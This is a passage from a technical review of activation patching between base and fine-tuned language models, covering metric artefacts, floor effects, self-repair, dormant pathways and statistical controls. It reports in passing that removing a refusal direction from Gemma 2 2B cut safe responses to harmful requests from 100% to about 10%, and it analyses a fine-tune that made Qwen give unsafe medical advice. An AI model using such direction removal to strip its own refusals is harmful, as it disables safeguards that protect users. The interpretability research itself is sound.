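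Both LoRAs roughly doubled the base model's accuracy of 36.3%. The unsuccessful patch, which reached 37.3%, copied the coordinates of the trained circles and was no more effective than copying a random subspace of the same size. The successful one copied the directions along which the two models' layer-18 states differed most:

| Directions copied, of 4,096 | From the answer-trained model | From the circle-trained model | Random directions |
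|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Donor's own accuracy | 71.9% | 73.3% | |

The 73.0% therefore required 64 directions. The random control makes it unlikely that the number of directions alone explains the gain.

These results are weak evidence about whether a base model can read a fine-tuned encoding, because each LoRA changed the feed-forward block of only one layer, either 3 or 4. The base and fine-tuned models have identical weights from layer 5 onwards, so their later layers process a layer-18 state in the same way. A difference in those layers therefore can't explain why the circle patch failed.

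A more likely reason is that the copied circles represent the two numbers to be added, while the useful change at layer 18 concerns their sum. To test what the top 16 directions carry, the researchers replaced each prompt's coordinates with the average over all prompts with the same sum. With averages from the circle-trained model, the base model reached 60.5%. Averaging over prompts with the same number of months to add gave only 22.2%, although the number of months explained more of the variance in the differences between the models' states (64%, compared with 44% for the sum). The variable that explains most of the difference between two models' states may therefore not be the one that improves the answer.

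The line-break experiment in the same paper shows how a partial patch can do harm. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue text wrapped to a fixed width and predict where each line ends. The base model missed by 13.5 characters on average, and a version trained to represent the character count more regularly missed by 7.3. Copying the three coordinates of the trained representation into the base model at layer 5 reduced its error only to 12.9.

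Copying the 16 directions with the largest differences raised the error from its unpatched level to 16.1. The error was 13.6 with 64 directions, 9.3 with 1,024, and 7.3 with the whole state. Copying the whole state was guaranteed to work because this LoRA changed only layers 0 to 5. The 16-direction patch probably failed because it combined coordinates from two models into a state that neither model normally produces. A researcher who tried only that patch could have concluded that the base model can't use the fine-tuned state.

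### How much of the encoding the models share

A sparse autoencoder allows a broader comparison of the models' encodings. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each state as a sum of a few of them. If a dictionary trained on the base model also reconstructs the fine-tuned model's states, the two models largely use the same directions.

Autoencoders trained on Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstruct the chat versions' states nearly as well as autoencoders trained on the chat models do. The exceptions are fewer than 1% of tokens, which have states with unusually large norms and include many start-of-text markers. Autoencoders trained on Gemma v1 2B do not reconstruct the states of Gemma's chat version well, and the chat version's weights are unusually far from the base model's. The quick weight comparison recommended at the start would identify such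 a pair before any patching.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. The share of variance that the base dictionaries failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, but by only another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

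On identical web text, the base and chat models' states had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For these tokens, Galichin and colleagues found that the base dictionary's error in reconstructing the chat state was 0.3 to 0.7 times the error from using the base state in its place, so the dictionary captured part of what had changed. But of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift.

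Galichin and colleagues ran a causal test on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 base-dictionary features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features were in both sets. From each set, they built the best approximation to the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation from the chat model's set cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one from the base model's set cut it only to about 70%. Adding the approximation from the chat model's set to harmless requests caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the one from the base model's set.

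This would explain why Du and colleagues' base refusal directions worked poorly in Gemma's chat model. The two models can share a dictionary and still use different features for the same request. However, a dictionary with many more features than the state has dimensions can reconstruct states well even if a feature means different things in the two models. Testing whether the base model's later layers respond correctly to an unfamiliar combination of features requires a patch.

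### Readable states that work only together

Even a state that a simple classifier can read may have little effect when patched alone. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters store an instruction such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly." They patched the residual stream at the instruction's last token into a run in which a filler token replaced the instruction. The donor and recipient were the same model, so fine-tuning could not have caused a mismatch between them.

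Linear probes identified the task from these states with more than 98% accuracy, even across 200 rephrasings of each instruction. But patching one layer often improved the rank of the correct answer much less than patching two. For the flying question, patching layers 3 and 7 together had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of patching each separately.

Both patches are at the same token position, so the layer-7 patch overwrites everything the layer-3 patch contributed to that position's residual stream. The layer-3 patch can still matter because later tokens attend to the instruction's keys and values in the layers between. The instruction therefore seems to affect later tokens through attention at several layers, as the names do in Hochman and colleagues' experiments.

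The statistical support for superadditivity is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the ten layer combinations with the largest effects on each task, and this selection favours pairs whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Their main metric, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, also weights improvements unevenly. Moving from rank 10 to rank 5 adds 0.1, whereas moving from rank 5 to rank 1 adds 0.8. They report superadditivity with logits too, so the metric probably does not explain all of it.

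From a separate analysis of attention paths, they conclude that a pretrained model can already form these instruction states, but that the states can select which later computation answers the query only after instruction tuning. They did not patch a tuned state into the base model, which would have tested whether this ability lies in the state alone or also needs the tuned later layers.

### Patches that succeed through a dormant pathway

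A patch can also succeed when the copied information plays no part in the donor's own computation. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for a small part of the state that produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input:

```
hidden units:   h = (x, 0, x)
output:         y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
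```

The third unit passes the input's value to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is a dormant pathway. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the patch adds 2 to each of them, because the inputs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second. This activates the dormant pathway: the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied the third unit.

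Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The prompt is an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands some milk to someone. The model correctly continues with "Mary", and the patch was meant to make it prefer "John". The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. A result of 100% in the table means that the patch removed the model's average preference for the correct name.

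| State patched at the last token, layer 8 | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The "ignored part" of a direction is the part that the weights reading the patched state multiply by zero. In the feed-forward block, removing this part eliminates most of the patch's effect, even though the part has no effect on its own, as in the toy network. In the residual stream, most of the effect remains after the ignored part is removed, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as genuine.

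The method's developers dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They apply the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that later weights ignore leaves only 20% of the unit's effect, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer. Natural states usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can include an ignored part. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases.

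The reply shows that this test alone can't identify an illusion, but the comparison with the whole state doesn't depend on that test. Copying all the feed-forward neurons did not help, so the 46.7% gain requires a state in which one direction has changed and the others have not. Makelov and colleagues also argue that a consistent shift in the margin matters even when it rarely changes the answer, because several components may contribute to the same signal.

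Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the model's judgment of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the input's actual effect, rather than to produce the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess. If a learned direction transfers more of a behaviour between models than the whole state does, the extra transfer is not evidence that the direction isolates the behaviour better.

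A patch can succeed through a pathway that is normally silent, and this is hard to detect from the patched state. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models planted pathways that stayed silent on every test prompt, so they knew which patches depended on those pathways. On a pronoun task, patches that succeeded this way tended to be closer to normal states than other successful patches. A better test was to limit downstream neurons to the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, but it became unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only their combination was unusual.

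In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only for directions that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the genuine signal. The risk therefore depends heavily on how the researcher chose the direction. Liu and Chen's test is hard to apply when patching into a base model, because the base model may have few or no normal runs that show the fine-tuned behaviour.

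### Repairing a mismatch

Researchers can adjust the donor's state before patching it:

```
norm matching:      h_F · |h_B| / |h_F|
difference patch:   h_B(absent) + h_F(present) - h_F(absent)
fitted map:         M · h_F
```

Norm matching gives the patched state the same length as the state it replaces. This prevents an unusually long vector from outweighing later additions, but it leaves the direction unchanged. In the ten-degree example, it would do almost nothing, since the two models' states already have nearly the same length. If the length carries information, norm matching can also remove it.

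A difference patch adds only the change between two donor runs to the recipient's own state. In the example, it raises the base model's score from 0 to 1.97 because the shared coordinate cancels. It needs a matched pair of prompts, and it discards anything that is the same in both donor runs. If fine-tuning taught a model to answer every prompt in German, the relevant change could be in the discarded part. With a single prompt, adding the full difference between the two models to the base state gives the fine-tuned state, so the result is the same as an ordinary patch. Adding only part of that difference avoids this, but can cause the kind of damage seen in the line-break experiment.

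A fitted map converts the donor's states into the recipient's encoding. A rotation is the most restricted common choice. It would repair the patch completely in the ten-degree example, but in Zhou's experiment a fitted rotation left the interaction almost unchanged. A general linear map for states with 4,096 coordinates has about 16.8 million parameters. With fewer than 4,096 training states, it can usually match any targets exactly, so researchers have to test it on new prompts.

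The map can pass tests on new prompts even if it does part of the task itself. Suppose the donor's state contains the numbers 4 and 6 but not their sum, and the recipient's later layers need the sum. A linear map can add two numbers, so if a researcher trains it until the recipient answers correctly, it will work on new prompts too, although the donor never did the addition. Sutter and colleagues (2025), whom Tanyel and Ayvaz cite, raise this possibility because some fitted linear maps produced higher accuracy than the network itself.

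Training the map to match states instead of answers reduces this risk but can create the reverse problem. If the training pairs are the two models' states on the prompts where fine-tuning changed the behaviour, a perfect map turns each fine-tuned state into the base model's own state. The patch then has no effect, because the map has removed the change the researcher wanted to transfer. It is safer to fit the map on ordinary text where the models behave alike, then keep it fixed for the patching experiment. For a map trained on answers, the researcher can repeat the whole procedure with the base model as donor. If the base model's states also produce the fine-tuned behaviour, success with the fine-tuned states is not evidence that they contain anything new.

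## False asymmetries from metrics, baselines, prompts and backup components

One-way transfer can come from a real mismatch between the two models' encodings, but it can also come from the measurement. The choice of metric, prompts or patch sites can make equal effects look unequal. Later components can do the same if they compensate for a patch more strongly in one model than in the other.

### One pair of patches, three metrics

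Suppose each prompt has two possible answers and the effects of the state and the later computation simply add. The patches then look quite different depending on the metric:

| Metric | Base model | Both hybrids | Fine-tuned model | Patch into base | Patch into fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | −4 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −3 |
| Probability of the fine-tuned model's answer | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 | +0.25 | −0.61 |
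| Chooses that answer | no | no | yes | no change | answer lost |

Measured in logits, each patch transfers exactly half the gap, and the interaction is zero. Converting each margin *m* to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−m) changes the shares to 29% and 71%. Measured in accuracy, the shares are 0% and 100%, which looks like perfect one-way transfer.

This happens because probability is an S-shaped function of the margin, steep near zero and flat far from it. If all the margins were 2 higher, the hybrids would have a margin of +1. The patch into the base model would then add 0.61 to the probability, and the patch into the fine-tuned model would remove only 0.25. A general preference for one answer, such as "yes", can therefore determine which direction seems to work.

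The logit margin is the best of the three metrics for testing whether effects add. Probability and accuracy are closer to what a user would notice, and in the first example the patched base model still gives its old answer. The margin can also mislead, because it ignores every token except the two it compares. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the difference in probability alongside the difference in logits, partly because neighbouring tokens can absorb much of the probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also reports the share of trials in which the first token changes, but this counts any new token, including one that results from damage.

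Some asymmetries remain under every increasing rescaling of the metric. If both hybrids score strictly between the two unpatched models on a single prompt, some increasing rescaling makes the two effects equal. No such rescaling exists if the patch into the base model leaves its score unchanged or lowers it, while the patch into the fine-tuned model lowers that model's score. A complete failure in one direction, measured in logits, is therefore much stronger evidence of a real asymmetry than shares of 29% and 71%.

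Saturation inside the network remains even when the metric uses logits. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the attention score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. A patch that moves the score by 2 may have almost no effect in a model where the weight starts at 1%, and a large effect in one where it starts at 50%.

### Floors, ceilings and small gaps

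If a base model answers 2% of prompts correctly, a harmful patch can lower its accuracy by at most two percentage points, while the same harm could lower a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 90% to nearly zero. The patch then appears to transfer fully into the fine-tuned model and not at all into the base model, even if it only damages both.

A floor effect can also make a comparison between two patches meaningless. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, models complete three-token patterns such as ABA, in which the last token repeats the first. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 0% on this pattern, and patching one group of heads raised its score by only about 7 points. The paper therefore compares donors on ABB instead, where the patch had a much larger effect.

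Transferred shares become unstable when the two unpatched models score nearly the same. The share in each direction is the patch's effect divided by the gap between the models' scores, so a small gap magnifies any difference between the two effects. If the models differ by 0.1 logits and the patches change the margin by 0.08 and 0.02 logits, the shares are 80% and 20%, although the effects differ by only 0.06 logits.

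Laubrock reports raw patched scores alongside the unpatched ones, which makes the effect of normalization easy to check. The OLMo 2 base model's sensitivity to authorship was −0.12 unpatched and stayed between −0.17 and −0.05 across 12 layers when it received the fine-tuned model's text states. These changes are small, but the two models differ by only 0.38, so as shares of that difference they range from −18% to 13%.

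Papers differ in how they handle small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops prompt pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) leaves its ratios unclipped and checks that no gap is below 10⁻⁶, which prevents division by zero but still allows a gap of 0.001. In a related test, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides one average by another and treats the ratio as reliable only if the average effect in the denominator is at least 2.

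### Prompts that suit only one of the models

If both models are run on a chat template that the base model wasn't trained on, the base model's activations at the template markers can be close to arbitrary. Copying them into the fine-tuned model may remove almost any behaviour, because later tokens attend to the markers. The reverse patch may do little, because the base model continues the template like any other text. Transfer would then appear to be one-way for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

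Giving both models plain text avoids this problem, but the fine-tuned model may show the behaviour less strongly outside its usual format. Running the experiment in both formats shows whether the asymmetry depends on the template.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used plain text in experiments where models judge statements true or false, and also had to define which tokens count as an answer. The same word can be a different token after a space than after a line break, and a fine-tuned model may answer "True" where its base model answers "true". A metric that tracks only one of these tokens would count a switch between them as a change of verdict. The paper averages the logits of up to five spellings of each answer, which gives a rare spelling as much weight as a common one. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable tokens, as *Beyond Patching* does for tasks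 with many correct answers, avoids this equal weighting.

The models may also begin their answers differently. Asked for the capital of France, one may start with "Paris" and the other with "The capital". Scoring a patch on the first token would then mostly measure how the answer opens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* instead scores the whole answer by adding the log probability of each token given the correct tokens before it.

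The mix of tokens in a test set can create an interaction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, disturbed either the early or the late layers of a model and measured how well it predicted the token three positions ahead. Relative to disturbing the late layers, disturbing the early ones seemed to hurt predictions more on mathematics solutions than on encyclopedia text. This interaction was +0.025 to +0.043 in three models and could have been mistaken for evidence that early layers specialise in mathematics.

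The whole effect came from spaces, which are common prediction targets in the mathematics solutions. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70–91% of positions in those solutions, so accuracy on space targets rose from about 2% to 79–95%. Without these targets, the interaction was negative in all three models (−0.013 to −0.033).

A damaged hybrid could mislead in the same way, although the experiment did not involve patching between models. If joining two models makes one hybrid answer "TRUE" to everything, the patch will look successful on a test set where most correct answers are "TRUE". Balancing the correct answers in the test set and reporting results for each answer separately would expose the problem.

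### Testing only where the models disagree

Researchers often keep only the prompts that the fine-tuned model gets right and the base model gets wrong. This gives a large gap on every prompt, but it also fixes the fine-tuned model's unpatched accuracy at 100% and the base model's at 0%, so patching can only raise the base model's accuracy and can only lower the fine-tuned model's.

Suppose a patch damages the recipient so badly that it picks at random among four options:

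| Prompts | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Both hybrids | Patch into base | Patch into fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 60% | 25% | −25 points | −35 points |
| Only those where the models disagree in this way | 0% | 100% | 25% | +25 points | −75 points |

The patched base model's accuracy across all prompts is well below its unpatched accuracy, which reveals the damage. When only the selected prompts are scored, the same damage looks like partial transfer into the base model and much stronger transfer into the fine-tuned one.

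Gautam and colleagues used prompts selected this way. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt the same way whether or not misleading text surrounds it. One version makes the model's residual-stream states match in the two cases. Suggesting a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question raised Gemma-3-4B's rate of choosing that answer by 52 percentage points before this training and by 0.1 points afterwards.

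They then copied the trained model's layer-26 state at the last prompt token into the untrained model. The subset contained only questions that the trained model answered correctly and on which the untrained model chose the suggested wrong answer. The patch produced the correct answer on 78% of them.

This is well above the 33% expected if the patch only made the model reject the suggestion and pick randomly among the other three options. But the subset does not show how often the patch would spoil answers that the untrained model already gets right. The researchers also patched only into the untrained model, so the result does not show whether the trained model depends on that state.

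The patch site also calls for caution, because layer 26 of 34 at the last prompt token is fairly close to the output. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves the final block out of a similar analysis because a patch there nearly reproduces the donor's logits. Some computation remains after layer 26, but the state there may already contain much of the answer.

Gautam and colleagues also tried a donor trained to match outputs instead of internal states, and patches from it had only marginal effects. This is a weak control because the training had hardly changed how Gemma-3-4B responded to the suggestion (52.0 percentage points before and 52.4 after).

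Selection can also capture chance differences. Suppose a base model that samples its answers gets a question right half the time. If a researcher selects the question after one wrong answer, asking again without a patch will "recover" the right answer half the time. Measuring both baselines again after selection removes this effect. Zhou's tokens were chosen where the two models first disagree, which raises a similar concern, so the check at later disagreements mattered.

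### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a component from a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues observed this between layers of Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied it in individual attention heads in 2024. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, Rushing and Nanda attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons, and thought a single mechanism unlikely.

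Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of a loss different models repair. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Retrieval heads find "Mary" and raise its score, and copy-suppression heads then lower it somewhat. If the researchers disable retrieval heads, the suppression heads have less to suppress, which restores part of the margin. Other components respond as well. The accounting is exact:

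```
loss at the output = direct contribution removed
                     - reduction in suppression
                     - net response of other components
                     - change due to final normalisation
```

Disabling the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from other components. Repair varied greatly among the Pythia models, although they were all trained on the same data in the same order. After losing 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 and ended slightly above its original margin. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12.

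To see what this means for a patch between models, let D be the change in the margin that the patched state would cause if later components did not respond. If they offset a share r_B of it in the base model and r_F in the fine-tuned model, then:

```
S     = (1 - r_B) · D
N     = (1 - r_F) · D
N - S = (r_B - r_F) · D
```

Repair can create a large asymmetry when one model repairs more than the other, whereas equal repair only makes both effects smaller. Suppose a base model repaired as much as the small Pythia, and its fine-tuned version as little as the large Pythia. A state with the same direct effect of 0.5 logits in both models would then give S = −0.05 and N = 0.38, which would look like clear one-way transfer.

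The differences that researchers have found between base and fine-tuned models are smaller. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict and tracked units that compensated. These units restored the following shares of the lost margin:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 24–25% | 8–11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |

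If repair were 25% in the base model and 10% in the fine-tuned one, S would be 0.75 × D and N would be 0.90 × D. Repair of this size could exaggerate an asymmetry but could not produce one-way transfer by itself. The comparison covers only one task and the units Ahmad and colleagues tracked.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) seems to report the opposite. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili trained GPT-2 small on the sentence-completion task and found that the repair of one retrieval head grew with training. A backup head also became a main one, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits after three epochs. But they measured repair in logits, and the model's whole margin also grew, from 6.3 after one epoch to 26.8 after 100, so more repair in logits can still be a smaller share of the total. In Qwen, too, the largest compensating neuron responded more strongly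 in absolute terms after instruction tuning, but the share restored was lower.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "repair" is a misleading name because the compensating units already oppose the verdict in the intact model. In their account, this opposition is proportional to the strength of the signal the units receive, so a weaker signal produces less opposition. Of 81 units they tested, 68 responded linearly to the signal, although 16 of these reinforced the verdict instead of opposing it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the range. If this account is right, a patch that only weakens a signal should also trigger compensation in proportion to the change.

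An asymmetry caused by repair is a real difference in the later computation, unlike one caused by the curve of a metric. But it reflects general compensation and does not show that the recipient failed to read the state. Gupta and colleagues tested the role of backup heads by holding them at their normal output after the damage. As a control, they did the same with heads that hardly respond. In a hybrid run, a researcher could hold suspected backup heads at the recipient's unpatched values and attribute the asymmetry to repair if it disappears.

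A random change of the same size is another useful comparison. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses such changes in a vision model and finds that how the model compensates for a removed block depends on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

### The 17-head patch and its search

The experiment on bad medical advice described earlier illustrates several of these problems. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the fine-tuning changed through a LoRA. A judge rated answers to 36 new questions without knowing which method had produced them:

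| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, unchanged | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads patched from the base model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |

In the prompting baseline, three examples were enough to restore most of the fine-tuned model's safe answers, though nine answers remained unsafe. The model could evidently still give safe advice, so a patch only needed to restore that behavior. Making the base model give harmful advice may be harder. A fair comparison of the two directions would include the matching baseline, with harmful examples in the base model's prompt.

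The author describes the effect as one-way but tested the two directions differently. The author patched the 17 heads only into the fine-tuned model. In the other direction, the author added a single vector, the average difference between the two models' states. The author lists a result from the missing reverse patch among those that would change their mind.

The single vector allows a like-for-like comparison on 15 questions. Removing it from the fine-tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6, and adding it to the base model lowered the number from 14 to 9, so the two effects are equal by this count. The asymmetry appears only in the unsafe answers, which fell from 12 to 5 in the fine-tuned model but rose only from 0 to 2 in the base model. A random vector of the same size also produced one unsafe answer, so the evidence is thin.

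This result also depends on the metric. On multiple-choice questions, adding the vector moved the base model's margin for the safe answer from +25.1 to −0.2, while the random vector lowered it only to +19.9. Most of the written answers remained safe, even though the change in margin looks like nearly complete transfer of the harmful behaviour.

The search can produce a false null. The 1,008 sites were 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward blocks. The search ranked them by how much the LoRA had changed their weights and patched the top 200 one at a time. It then combined the best sites step by step, rejecting any addition that lowered the score on unrelated science questions by more than a fixed amount.

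On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search stopped after five sites, and patching them barely changed the model. The search used a limit based on Qwen's science scores, which was far too strict for Llama because Llama's scores span a smaller range. After a sweep of 13 settings for this limit, the search found 14 sites. With these patched, 19 of 30 answers were safe, compared with 3 before and 24 for Llama's base model. If a patching study had applied the strict limit in only one direction, its results would have shown one-way transfer.

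Searching many sites for the largest effect can also produce a false asymmetry. If 1,008 sites have no true effect and their measurements contain only independent, normally distributed noise, the largest measurement will still be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero on average. The reverse patch at that site was not part of the search, so its expected measurement is zero. The patch then seems to transfer in only one direction. To avoid this, a researcher can search equally hard in both directions and measure the chosen sites again on new prompts.

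### Controls for each fault

| Possible fault | Control | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the patching code | Patch each model with its own state on the same prompt | Any change beyond rounding |
| General disturbance | Random sites, or random vectors of the same length | An effect like that of the real patch |
| Effect common to all fine-tuned states | Donor fine-tuned on unrelated data | The same effect |
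| Curved or saturated metric | Logits, probabilities and written answers | The asymmetry vanishes or reverses |
| Prompt format | Plain text and chat format | The asymmetry appears in only one |
| Selection of prompts or sites | New prompts, with fresh baselines | The asymmetry shrinks |
| Backup components | Hold them at their unpatched values | The asymmetry disappears |
| Nothing to transfer | Put the same information in the prompt | No gain from the prompt either |

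Patching random sites can have a nonzero effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* copies states from a prompt with ten examples of a pattern into a prompt with one, within the same model. The table gives the accuracy after patching the rule-carrying heads with states from a matched donor, and under the paper's two controls, described earlier.

| Model and pattern | Unpatched | Matched donor | Donor with other tokens | Random heads |
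|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ABA | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ABB | 57.0% | 84.0% | 78.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ABA | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |

Random heads lowered accuracy in Gemma and raised it in Llama. A patching study therefore needs a random-head control in each recipient model, because subtracting one model's random effect from the other's patch effect could create a false asymmetry.

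Results from the donor with different tokens suggest that the heads in Llama carry only the rule, while in Gemma about a third of the effect on ABA depends on the donor having the same tokens. When patching between models, the right donor depends on the behaviour. If fine-tuning taught a model to answer everything in German, a state from an unrelated prompt should transfer the behaviour too, so its success would not count against the patch. Its success would count against the patch if fine-tuning had taught the model a particular fact.

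*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) swaps donors in this way ten times for each test item. Donors from the same item restored about all of the effect or more, whereas the average restoration from other items' donors was negative. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) adds donors that have the same answer but require a different computation. If these donors work equally well, the patch may be copying only the answer.

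The last row of the table matters most for null results. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested whether states from one model could help another answer 396 questions. The recipient scored 8.8% without help and 9.3% with the donor's state added, a difference within the margin of error. Passing the information as text gave 8.3%. If text does not help either, the patch's failure is weak evidence about whether the recipient can read the donor's state.

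Finally, as already noted, N − S needs its own interval. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) fixed in advance that an effect must exceed 1 nat to count, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient cut-off later. Applied to each direction separately, however, such a rule would label effects of 0.9 and 1.1 as one-way transfer. Resampling the prompts gives an interval for the difference itself, in the notation used earlier:

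```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw the same number of prompts, with replacement
    S   = mean( m_BF - m_B )
    N   = mean( m_F  - m_FB )
    gap = mean( m_F  - m_B )
    save N - S  and  (N - S) / gap
report the middle 95% of each set of saved values
```

Each draw uses the same prompts for both directions, so differences in prompt difficulty affect both alike. If the gap is close to zero, the interval for the second quantity becomes very wide, and only the raw difference is worth reporting. The interval covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. Results varied a lot between random seeds in Zhou's experiment with invented codes, so a claim about a training method also requires several fine-tuned models.
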